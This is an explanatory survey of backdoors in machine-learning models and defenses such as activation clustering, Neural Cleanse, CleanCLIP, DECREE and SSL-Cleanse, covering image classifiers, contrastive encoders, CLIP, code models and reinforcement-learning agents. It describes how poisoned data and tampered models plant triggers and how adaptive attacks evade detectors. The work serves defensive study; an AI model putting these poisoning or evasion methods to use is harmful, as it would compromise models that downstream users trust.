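# Detecting and removing backdoors in encoders, image generators, code models and reinforcement-learning agents

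## Backdoors and the assumption of a target label

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early example in a classifier of U.S. street signs. The classifier recognized stop signs correctly unless they carried a yellow Post-it note, which made it label them as speed-limit signs. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

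That small drop is why backdoors are hard to notice. A customer will usually check a model on held-out examples, but only the attacker knows the trigger, so those examples almost certainly do not contain it. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Such an alteration typically works on one image, while a trigger works on nearly any image because someone trained the model to respond to it.

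Attackers mainly insert backdoors either by adding altered examples to data that somebody else will train on, or by tampering with a model before handing it over or publishing it. Gu and colleagues considered companies that outsource training and developers who download a ready-made model and adapt it. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their U.S. sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a third party who adds a backdoor to a clean published model and puts the result back on GitHub for others to download. A defender who trained on poisoned data still has the data and can search it, while one who downloaded a finished model may have little more than the model and some clean inputs.

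The simplest trigger is a patch, a small block of pixels or a sticker that covers part of the image. A blended trigger spreads a second picture faintly over the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a key picture k (a Hello Kitty cartoon, in one test) into each photograph x as α·k + (1 − α)·x. They used a small α in the training data, which a person might inspect, and a larger one during the attack. A warping trigger bends the image slightly along a fixed pattern of displacements. Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced it in *WaNet* because people are bad at spotting small distortions. Their human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of patched and 1.4% of blended ones.

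### Scoring attacks and defenses

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender tries to bring the ASR close to zero and lose as little clean accuracy as possible. Images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class would inflate the ASR, so Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, compute it only on test images from the other 99 of their 100 categories.

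The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or inserted, and it can be very small. In the face-recognition experiments of Chen and colleagues, 57 pictures of faces with sunglasses added, in a training set of around 600,000, were enough for an ASR above 90%. A low overall rate can still mean heavy poisoning of one class. Tejankar and colleagues use as few as 650 poisoned images among 127,000, about 0.5%, but those 650 are half of the images in the target category.

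Some defenses give each model or training example a suspicion score. Researchers often evaluate these defenses by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes just AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off between suspicious and innocent items. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) uses it for that reason, on the grounds that any particular cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A defender who has to accept or reject a model still needs a cut-off.

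### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed their method for a defender who has the training data but cannot verify that any of it is clean. A backdoored network may give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a Post-it note, but it relies on different features for each. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers produced by the network's internal units.

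The defender trains the network on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender next sorts these activations by class, which requires labels. Within each class, the defender compresses the activations to about ten dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

K-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poison. A quick way is to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes in these experiments split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while a handwritten-digit class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without one of the groups and then use it to classify the examples left out. The network mostly gives clean examples the label they already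 have, and poisoned ones the label of the class they originally came from. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering distinguished poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

These results are very good, but they come from easy data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that a subtle trigger, such as a single altered pixel in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, leaves poisoned and clean images poorly separated in the network's features. The size test would probably also work poorly when half of the target class is poisoned, because a clean class also splits evenly.

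Sorting by class is necessary. If a defender split the whole training set in two, the split would most likely follow the largest natural differences between kinds of image, leaving a few hundred poisoned examples mixed in with clean ones. Tejankar and colleagues therefore rule the method out for unlabeled data.

### Neural Cleanse

Activation clustering needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a model without it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search that needs only the model and a set of correctly labeled clean images.

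Trigger inversion, a way of recovering a backdoor's likely trigger, rests on the argument that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every image a stop sign would require changing a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor that targets "stop sign", a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The defender therefore treats each label in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to images of all other classes.

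The pattern consists of a picture Δ and a mask m, whose entries run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it), so that a stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The search then adjusts m and Δ to minimize

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

where f is the model, yₜ is the label under suspicion, ℓ is the error measured against that label, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which serves as the size of the trigger. The weight λ sets how hard the search presses for a small trigger, and Wang and colleagues tune it as they go so that the pattern still converts more than 99% of the images. The label yₜ sits inside the formula, and the defender has to solve the problem once for every label the model can output.

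The last step is to decide whether any recovered trigger is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search returns triggers of size 100, 95, 105, 98, 102, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 12. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 4.5, 5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 87.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data and gives about 3.7. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number. The last label's index is about 23.6, far above the threshold of 2. The label with size 105 has the next highest index, about 1.5, but it would not be flagged even if its index exceeded 2, because only unusually small triggers are suspicious.

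Medians suit this test better because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The standard deviation of the same ten sizes is roughly 27, which would put the suspicious label only about three standard deviations from the mean.

Results on real models are less dramatic. Wang and colleagues tested six infected models, which all had an index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2. To repair a model, they stamped the recovered trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one more pass. This step also requires labels, and it reduced the ASR of the original trigger to at most 6.7%.

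The index has known weaknesses even for classifiers. On a traffic-sign model with 32-by-32-pixel images, white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out from the triggers for clean labels. The calculation also fails when the triggers for different labels are too similar. If seven of the ten triggers above had been exactly 100, the median absolute deviation would be zero and the index undefined. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses), avoids this by setting a minimum deviation of 5% of the median. It also reports the highest index over all classes, since a real defender does not know which class to check.

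Warping violates a different assumption, that a trigger is a small patch. Nguyen and Tran found that Neural Cleanse detected their first networks, which had learned pixel-level artifacts of the warp. They then trained the networks to ignore random warps and respond only to the chosen one, and the defense no longer detected them. A defender could in principle fix this by searching for other kinds of trigger while keeping the rest of the procedure, including the loop over labels.

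### What stands in for the target label

The loop over labels is harder to replace. It is slow when there are many labels (5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283), and many models have no labels to loop over. Researchers have tried the classifier defenses on some of these models, with poor results. For example, Jia and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in classifiers built on a tampered encoder.

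An encoder turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that other systems use. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabeled images, often by contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image, such as two different crops, and pushes apart those of different images. The attacker targets an embedding, usually that of a picture they chose, and the backdoored encoder gives all triggered inputs embeddings close to it. There are no labels until someone trains a downstream classifier on the embeddings. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compares the crowded region around the target embedding to a classifier's target label, except that a defender has no list of regions to try one by one.

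CLIP, released by OpenAI, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained contrastively on 400 million image-caption pairs from the Internet. It can classify images without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose caption has the closest embedding. A caption therefore serves as the target label in a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and replaces their captions with ones that describe the target or, less conspicuously, adds the trigger only to images whose captions already mention the target. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the poisoned captions contain the word "banana", and the ASR is the share of triggered images that CLIP then classifies as a banana. This ASR can be computed only because the evaluators supply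 the list of classes. The backdoor also need not affect ordinary use. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked CLIP models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned web images, and none of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy.

A vision-language chat model takes an image and a question or instruction and writes a reply, typically by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. The attack target is text, such as a fixed sentence inserted into an otherwise reasonable description or a wrong answer to the question. Nobody can run a separate search for each sentence the model might write.

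A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Text-to-image systems steer this process with a written prompt. The attack target is an image, either a specific picture or any picture with a certain kind of content, and the trigger can be a pattern added to the starting noise or a word in the prompt.

Code models read or write computer programs. Some are classifiers, such as those that mark a function as vulnerable or safe, and for these the assumption of a target label still holds. For a model that writes code, the target is a piece of code, such as an insecure call in place of a safe one. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) runs activation clustering on poisoned programs, which is possible because a code model also has a last hidden layer whose activations can be recorded. But when the output is free-form, the defender has no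 obvious classes to sort the activations by.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, through trial and error with rewards. A backdoor's trigger may be a patch in the agent's view or a sequence of moves by an opponent, and its target is either an action or a whole course of play that ends in failure. When the agent has only a few possible actions, a defender could treat each one as a label and search for its trigger. But one odd move is often harmless, and the harm may come only from many moves in a row that each look ordinary.

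## What happens when classifier defenses are applied to models without labels

An encoder outputs embeddings rather than labels, so a defender who downloads one could try training a classifier on its embeddings and scanning that classifier. Feng and colleagues tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. They gave it a backdoor whose target was the embedding of a digit "one" from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They trained three downstream classifiers on this encoder, for the digits of SVHN, the animals and vehicles of STL-10, and the German traffic signs of GTSRB.

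Each classifier was scanned with Neural Cleanse and with ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation). ABS raises the activation of individual neurons, looks for any that push the output toward one label, and tries to recover a trigger from them. It scores each classifier by the attack success rate (ASR) of the recovered trigger, and a score above 0.88 counts as a detection.

| Downstream task | Includes the attacker's target | Neural Cleanse index (threshold 2) | ABS score (threshold 0.88) |
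|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners caught the backdoor on SVHN and missed it on the other two tasks, although the encoder was the same each time. A downstream classifier divides the embedding space into regions, one or more for each label. In the SVHN classifier, triggered images land in the region for "one", so adding a small pattern to almost any image gets it labeled "one", which is the kind of shortcut the scanners look for. The STL-10 classifier has no digit classes. Triggered images land in the same place as before, but none of the classes it learned belongs there, so a small pattern probably can't reliably produce any one label.

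A clean result could therefore mean that the encoder is clean or that the defender picked the wrong task. Trying more tasks helps little, because an encoder has many possible uses and the training data for some of them is private. Even the right task doesn't guarantee detection. The index of 2.18 is just above the threshold, and in a separate speed test with an SVHN target, Neural Cleanse missed one backdoored encoder even though the downstream task was SVHN.

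A backdoor that a defense misses can still do damage when the downstream task lacks the attacker's target class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, poisoned an encoder's CIFAR-100 training images and then used the encoder to classify CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The trigger cut the classifier's accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. When the attacker's target was a truck and the downstream task had no truck class, triggered images tended to be classified as similar objects, such as buses and trains.

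CLIP can work without a downstream classifier, so, as Feng and colleagues point out, there may be no trained classifier to scan. A defender could write a list of captions and treat them as labels, but this has the same problem as choosing a downstream task, because the scan can find the attacker's caption only if that caption, or one close to it, is on the list.

A defender can also use a meta-classifier, which takes whole models as inputs. The defender trains many clean and many backdoored models, extracts features from each, and trains the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. This does not require guessing the target, but it takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues calculate that a method called MNTD would need 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders. Citing *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, they say it takes 48 hours to create one backdoored encoder. At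 that rate, the backdoored half would take 98,304 hours, or about 11 years if the defender trained them one after another. The total time might be lower, since a defender can also backdoor copies of a finished encoder, which takes less training, but the clean half would still require thousands of full training runs.

### Intertwined learning

The defenders discussed so far had only the finished encoder. A defender who trains the encoder can also monitor the training and search the data. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that these measures help much less in contrastive learning than in supervised learning, where every image has a label.

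Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify images containing a trigger as trucks. In a supervised attack, the poisoned images are labeled "truck", and the network can learn to classify them from the trigger alone. It learns what trucks look like from the clean images. The clean and backdoor tasks are largely separate, and the network doesn't have to represent poisoned images and ordinary trucks similarly.

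Contrastive training has no labels for an attacker to change, so the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of trucks. Training then pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of each picture. The encoder has to learn both the trigger and the truck from these poisoned images, because they share only the truck with other truck pictures and only the trigger with the images used in the attack.

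The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues has a simplified model of this process. It assumes that the embedding of a poisoned image x* is a mixture of the embeddings of the clean image x and the trigger r:

f(x*) = (1 − α)·f(x) + α·f(r),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. Let a plus sign mark the second altered copy. Training increases the similarity between f(x*) and f(x*⁺), which multiplies out to

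(1 − α)²·f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) + α²·f(r)ᵀf(r⁺) + α(1 − α)·[f(x)ᵀf(r⁺) + f(r)ᵀf(x⁺)].

The first term aligns the two copies of the truck and the second aligns the two copies of the trigger. The third measures the similarity between truck and trigger, so training also tends to pull them together. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when α is 0.5 but only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9, so a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak.

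Real encoders follow the mixing formula only approximately, but experiments show the same rise and fall. With SimCLR, a common contrastive method, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 9.8% for a patch of size 1, 57.0% for a 5-by-5 patch and 0.1% for a 10-by-10 patch. In their supervised attacks, the ASR rose quickly with patch size and then stayed around 100%.

They also compared the two kinds of attack during training, using three image datasets and three contrastive methods, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Their main trigger, a spectral one, strengthens certain frequencies across the whole image. It is hard to see and survives the random cropping used in contrastive learning, which can cut off or distort a patch trigger. In the supervised attacks, the training loss (the error that training reduces) fell much faster for poisoned images than for clean ones, sometimes to zero within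 the first few passes through the data. In the contrastive attacks, the two losses fell at about the same pace, although the loss for poisoned images was slightly lower on the two harder datasets.

The embeddings showed a similar contrast. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class and looked up their nearest neighbors in a pool with 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images. For MoCo, another contrastive method, trained on CIFAR-100, around 31% of the neighbors were poisoned, and about the same share came from the target class. In the supervised attacks, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbors as images from an unrelated class.

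### How eight defenses performed

Li and colleagues tested eight defenses from supervised learning on CIFAR-10 encoders and on classifiers built on encoders. Four of them allow a direct comparison with a supervised attack, besides Neural Cleanse:

- Anti-backdoor learning flags the training examples whose loss drops fastest early on, then reverses the training on those examples.
- SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) checks whether the representations within a class look like a mixture of two groups.
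- Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor relies on them.
- STRIP lays other pictures over an input and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes.

| Defense and trigger | What the figure measures | Supervised attack | Contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning, spectral | Poisoned images found when flagging 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
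| SCAn, spectral | Poisoned images found at a 2% false-alarm rate | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch | Same | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, spectral | Anomaly index (threshold 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, patch | Same | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| STRIP, patch | Triggered images found at a 1% false-alarm rate | 2.4% | 0.8% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the supervised spectral attack to zero after removing about 240 neurons, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Against the contrastive version, clean accuracy fell along with the ASR, and eliminating the backdoor required removing almost all the neurons.

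The anti-backdoor learning result best supports the intertwined-learning account, because that defense depends directly on the difference in loss that contrastive training largely removes. The other rows are weaker evidence. Neural Cleanse also missed the spectral trigger in the supervised model, so only its patch result suggests that contrastive learning made the difference. STRIP was nearly useless against both patch attacks in the table. It found 30.6% of triggered images at the same false-alarm rate only when the supervised attacker had also put false labels on images from other classes.

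SCAn did almost as well on the contrastive patch attack as on the supervised one. How much worse it does on contrastive attacks also depends on which supervised result is used for comparison. In their 2022 paper, Li and colleagues reported that SCAn found 97.0% of supervised patch triggers at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, while the 2023 paper gives 51.5% for a supervised patch attack at the same rate.

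The other three defenses also failed against contrastive attacks. Activation clustering could not identify the target class even when Li and colleagues supplied the labels, because some clean classes showed more sign of containing two clusters than the target class did. Decoupling discards training examples that the finished model classifies with low confidence, but the model was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones. Training a new classifier on a different dataset did not remove the backdoor either. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 18.1%.

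Poisoned images are still detectable in principle. Li and colleagues noticed that triggered images formed a much tighter cluster than any clean class, so they filtered the training data by removing the densest clusters. With 1% of the data poisoned, this removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, and retraining gave an ASR of 13.3%. The result was sensitive to the settings. With a larger minimum cluster size, the filter removed 80.1% of the poisoned images and the retrained model's ASR was 43.8%.

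They also had some success with pruning that uses only the model's weights. It reduced the spectral attack's ASR from 98.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at 80.4%, but it worked over a much narrower range of settings than it did against the supervised attack. Contrastive learning thus defeats several ways of separating poisoned from clean data, but it doesn't make the two indistinguishable.

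### Anti-backdoor learning on CLIP

Without labels, a defender of CLIP can instead check whether each image matches its caption. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) adapted anti-backdoor learning to a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They used a separate, clean CLIP model to score how well each image matched its caption, and flagged the 10,000 worst matches. A photograph of a dog with a caption about a banana, for instance, should score badly. While training the new model, they added a penalty proportional to the average squared similarity of the flagged pairs, which pushes the similarity between each pair's image and caption embeddings toward zero.

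The adaptation did not work against any of the four attacks tested. The attack success rate was between 88.2% and 99.9%, about the same as without the defense. The method flagged 64.7% of the poisoned pairs with a patch trigger and 54.3% of those with a blended trigger. It flagged just 3 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs in an attack that puts the trigger only on images whose captions already mention a banana, because those images and captions match.

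Catching nearly two-thirds of the poison still left about 530 patched pairs in the training data. In another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 75 patched pairs among 3 million were enough for an attack success rate of 95.3%, so a filter for this kind of data has to find nearly all of the poisoned pairs.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to detect poisoned pairs by how quickly CLIP learned them. Unlike the image encoders that Li and colleagues studied, CLIP learned poisoned pairs faster than clean ones, as measured by the similarity between image and caption. The replaced captions may explain the difference, because a false caption works much like a false label. In a dataset of 1.5 million pairs with 1,000 blended triggers, they flagged the 5,000 pairs with the highest similarity at epoch 8, but only 368 of these were poisoned, and the ASR was still 98.5% after the attempted unlearning.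 The best epoch for detection also varied with the number of poisoned pairs, which a real defender would not know.

### Three reasons for failure

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger label by label, so it cannot be used on an encoder, which has no labels, or on CLIP without a fixed list of captions. The same problem rules out a label-by-label search on chat models, image generators and code generators, but not on code classifiers or agents with few possible actions. Defenders may be able to get around this for encoders, because triggered inputs still share a target even if the defender cannot name it. DECREE, a detector built by Feng and colleagues, looks for a small pattern that makes the embeddings of many different images nearly identical.

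The evidence that no training signal separates poisoned examples from clean ones comes from image encoders trained contrastively on poisoned data. It applies only partly to CLIP, where a signal exists but misses too many poisoned examples. It isn't relevant when an attacker tampers with a finished encoder and publishes it, because the defender never sees the poisoned training. It is also weak evidence about generators, code models or agents. A code generator, for example, learns to predict a specific next piece of code, which is closer to supervised learning, so its poisoned examples might be easier to separate.

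The output a defender must examine is not a single class in chat models, image generators, code generators, and agents whose backdoor targets a whole course of play. A backdoored chat model might add the same sentence to a thousand different image descriptions, and a code generator might put the same insecure call into a thousand different programs. The full outputs may all differ, so a search for inputs that produce the same result could miss the backdoor. The defender first has to decide which part of the output to compare. An image generator that always produces one fixed picture when triggered is an easier case, closer to an encoder with a single target embedding.

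## DECREE: finding a backdoored image encoder without labels

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, starts with a clean encoder that has already been trained. The attacker chooses a class that a downstream classifier is likely to have, such as trucks, and finds a picture of it on the Internet to use as a reference image. They then train a copy of the encoder to give triggered images almost the same embedding as the reference image, while keeping the clean encoder's embeddings for the reference image and for ordinary images. A customer who trains a classifier on this copy never sees the trigger. But if the classifier learns to label the reference image as a truck, it will probably label every triggered image as a truck too.

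Jia and colleagues tried this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a 10-by-10 white square as the trigger and STL-10 as the downstream task. The ASR was 99.7%, and clean accuracy was 76.2%, almost the same as with the clean encoder. The ASR depended heavily on the reference image. Of three truck pictures, one gave that 99.7%, while the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2%, apparently because the classifier misclassified them. Using all three together gave 99.2%. When Jia and colleagues stopped trying to preserve ordinary embeddings, clean accuracy fell to 50.1% and the ASR fell to 9.1%, since the damaged classifier no longer recognized the reference image.

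This kind of attack leaves a trace that doesn't depend on the downstream task, because triggered pictures of dogs, ships and airplanes all get embeddings close to one point. Feng and colleagues measured the effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are averages over 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images:

| Encoder | Similarity without the trigger | Similarity with the trigger |
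|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

The trigger made the backdoored encoder's embeddings nearly identical, but it made the clean encoder's only slightly more alike. Without the trigger, the embeddings were about equally alike in both encoders, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search for one.

### How the search works

*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which presents a later defense, credits DECREE as the first method for detecting whether an encoder contains a backdoor. DECREE needs the encoder and some unlabeled images, usually 1,000 in the experiments. As in Neural Cleanse, the trigger consists of a picture Δ and a mask m, which is 1 where Δ fully replaces the image.

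DECREE starts with a random trigger, stamps it on a batch of N images, and runs the stamped images x′ through the encoder E. It then computes the average similarity over all pairs of images p and q in the batch:

S = (1/N²) · Σₚ Σ_q cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)).

The search adjusts m and Δ to

minimize |m|, subject to S > 0.99.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, DECREE compares the stamped images only with each other, so it can find the attacker's target without knowing what it is, and one search is enough. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, with 1 for a pixel that stays. Their printed formula still minimizes |m|, but the quantity they mean is the size of 1 − m.)

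A clean encoder can also meet the constraint. If the mask is 1 everywhere, every image turns into the same picture and S is exactly 1. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore the size of the pattern that the search needs. Neural Cleanse judges size by comparing the triggers for different labels, but DECREE has only one trigger, so it divides by the size of the input instead:

P = |m| / max‖x‖₁.

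P is the size of the recovered trigger divided by the largest sum of pixel values an input can have. For 32-by-32 color images, the published figures imply a denominator of 3,072, which is the sum for an all-white image with three color values per pixel. DECREE classifies an encoder as backdoored if its P is below 0.1. For a backdoor with a 10-by-10 white square, the recovered trigger had a size of 114, so P was 114/3,072, or 0.037.

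The square covers 9.8% of the image. Feng and colleagues attribute the lower score to the encoder learning only part of the trigger. Even a 14-by-14 square, which covers 19.1%, scored 0.049. They consider 0.1 a safe threshold because a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous. This is reasonable for patches, but a blended or spectral trigger can cover the whole image and still be hard to see.

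### Tests on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, ranging from small networks trained on CIFAR-10 to versions of OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. The attack targets were pictures of a "priority" road sign, a house number "one" and a truck. For some CLIP encoders, the target was instead a set of captions containing one of these words.

DECREE classified every encoder correctly in 14 of these 18 settings. In three others, accuracy was 96.7% because DECREE wrongly flagged the same two clean encoders, which were counted once for each target. In the remaining setting, where the target of the CLIP encoders was captions about "one", accuracy was 87.5% because DECREE missed 3 of 12 backdoors. Overall, it found 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones.

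Caption targets are harder to detect because the attacker uses several templates, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one", so the target is a group of embeddings rather than a single point. A slightly higher threshold would have caught the three missed encoders, but a defender would have to know that the target was text to choose it.

DECREE scanned an encoder in 15 to 20 seconds. On the same kind of encoder, Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes and ABS about 3 to 6. Both also had to be run on a downstream classifier, which took more than an hour to train.

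The defender doesn't need the encoder's training data either. Feng and colleagues scanned encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with images from STL-10, and the scores still clearly separated the clean encoders from the backdoored ones. The CLIP results also show this, since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. A substitute dataset probably works because the attacker built the trigger to work on images from other people's tasks. In one test, the number of images made little difference: the average score was 0.034 with 50 images and 0.037 with 1,000.

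These results are for strong backdoors with an easy trigger. Feng and colleagues kept an encoder with an image target only if its ASR was at least 99%. The main tests used a white square in the lower right corner as the trigger. In a smaller test with other patches, green and purple squares scored about 0.08, much closer to the threshold.

The DECREE paper also tests an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how DECREE works and adds a penalty to the training objective for similarity among triggered images. The table shows averages over ten encoders for each penalty weight α.

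| Weight α | Clean accuracy | ASR | DECREE score (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the attacker escaped detection with a score of 0.14, but the ASR dropped from 99.9% to 69.9% (Feng and colleagues' appendix gives the starting figure as 99.7%). The penalty interferes with the attack, which needs all triggered images to have nearly the same embedding.

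This is encouraging, but a backdoor that works on 70% of triggered images is still dangerous. The threshold also falls between the second and third rows of the table, so an attacker could presumably find a weight that just escapes detection and keeps the ASR between 70% and 94%.

### Backdoors that DECREE misses

The adaptive attack has two conflicting requirements, since triggered images have to be close to the target but far from each other. However, a backdoor doesn't need a similarity of 0.99. A downstream classifier assigns a whole region of the embedding space to trucks, and triggered images could be about as spread out within it as real trucks are. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of BadEncoder that explicitly aligns the distributions of embeddings to make triggered images harder to distinguish. If triggered images don't form an unusually dense cluster,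 DECREE would probably need a large pattern to meet its constraint, as it does for a clean encoder.

DECREE can also miss triggers that cover the whole image. It missed the spectral trigger of Li and colleagues, which works on encoders, with a score of about 0.23. Not all image-wide triggers work on encoders. When Feng and colleagues first tried WaNet's warping trigger and another image-wide trigger in BadEncoder, the ASR was only about 10%, which is what guessing would give with ten classes.

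DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor, a data-poisoning attack, with about the same score. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's weakness, since its ASR was below 10% in their test. Data poisoning alone doesn't defeat DECREE, which detected CorruptEncoder with a score of about 0.08. CorruptEncoder also poisons the training data, but it uses a patch and has a high ASR.

Later attack papers report more failures. *IPBA* (2025) and *DSBA* (2026) use triggers that are hard to see, and in both papers every trigger scored above 0.1.

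The most recent independent test of DECREE is in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which studied a backdoor that stays dormant until a customer fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. DECREE flagged none of the five encoders tested before fine-tuning and none of the five tested afterwards. The misses before fine-tuning are unsurprising, because triggered images don't yet produce the outcome the attacker wants. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 87%, so DECREE missed working backdoors, although the trigger is not the kind of small patch it was designed to find.

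Ten encoders are a small sample, and people who present a new attack have an incentive to show that defenses fail. But Jin and colleagues also report that CLIP-Inspector, a detector made for CLIP, flagged all five CLIP models with this backdoor, while DeDe, which checks individual inputs instead of the encoder, did little better than chance.

### SSL-Cleanse

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, aimed to detect SSL-Backdoor and the spectral attack. They report that DECREE's accuracy on these attacks is about 50%, which a detector would get by calling every encoder clean if half of them were. Their method loops over clusters of embeddings, whereas Neural Cleanse loops over labels. This is possible because encoders tend to put images of the same kind close together, even without labels.

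The defender runs a sample of unlabeled images through the encoder and groups the embeddings with k-means, which requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. To choose it, SSL-Cleanse tries many numbers and gives each a silhouette score, the average over all images of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the image's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An image with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. A score close to 1 means that the image fits its cluster well, and a negative score means that it would fit better elsewhere.

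A standard method plots these scores against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends most. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, it picked 20. With so few clusters, the attacker's target class would probably share a cluster with several others, so the search would have no clear target. Zheng and colleagues first smooth the curve by averaging neighboring scores, and the method then picked 100. They report that this change improved detection accuracy by 30%, to 80%.

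SSL-Cleanse then looks for a trigger for each cluster. It repeatedly draws an image xᵢ from the cluster and an image xⱼ from a different one, stamps the trigger on xⱼ to get x′ⱼ, and adjusts the trigger to minimize

−cos(f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ)) + λ·|m|,

where f is the encoder and λ has the same role as in Neural Cleanse. A second search replaces |m| with |m·Δ|, the total of the trigger's pixel values. This allows a faint trigger that covers the whole image, so it is better suited to the spectral attack. SSL-Cleanse computes the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse for both measures, and flags the encoder if any cluster's trigger is unusually small by either one.

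Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders, half of them backdoored, across both attacks, two datasets and three training methods. Detection accuracy was 81.3% overall and ranged from 76% to 88%. In total, they found 450 of the 600 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean ones. DECREE's figures are much better, but they come from tests on attacks that are easier to detect.

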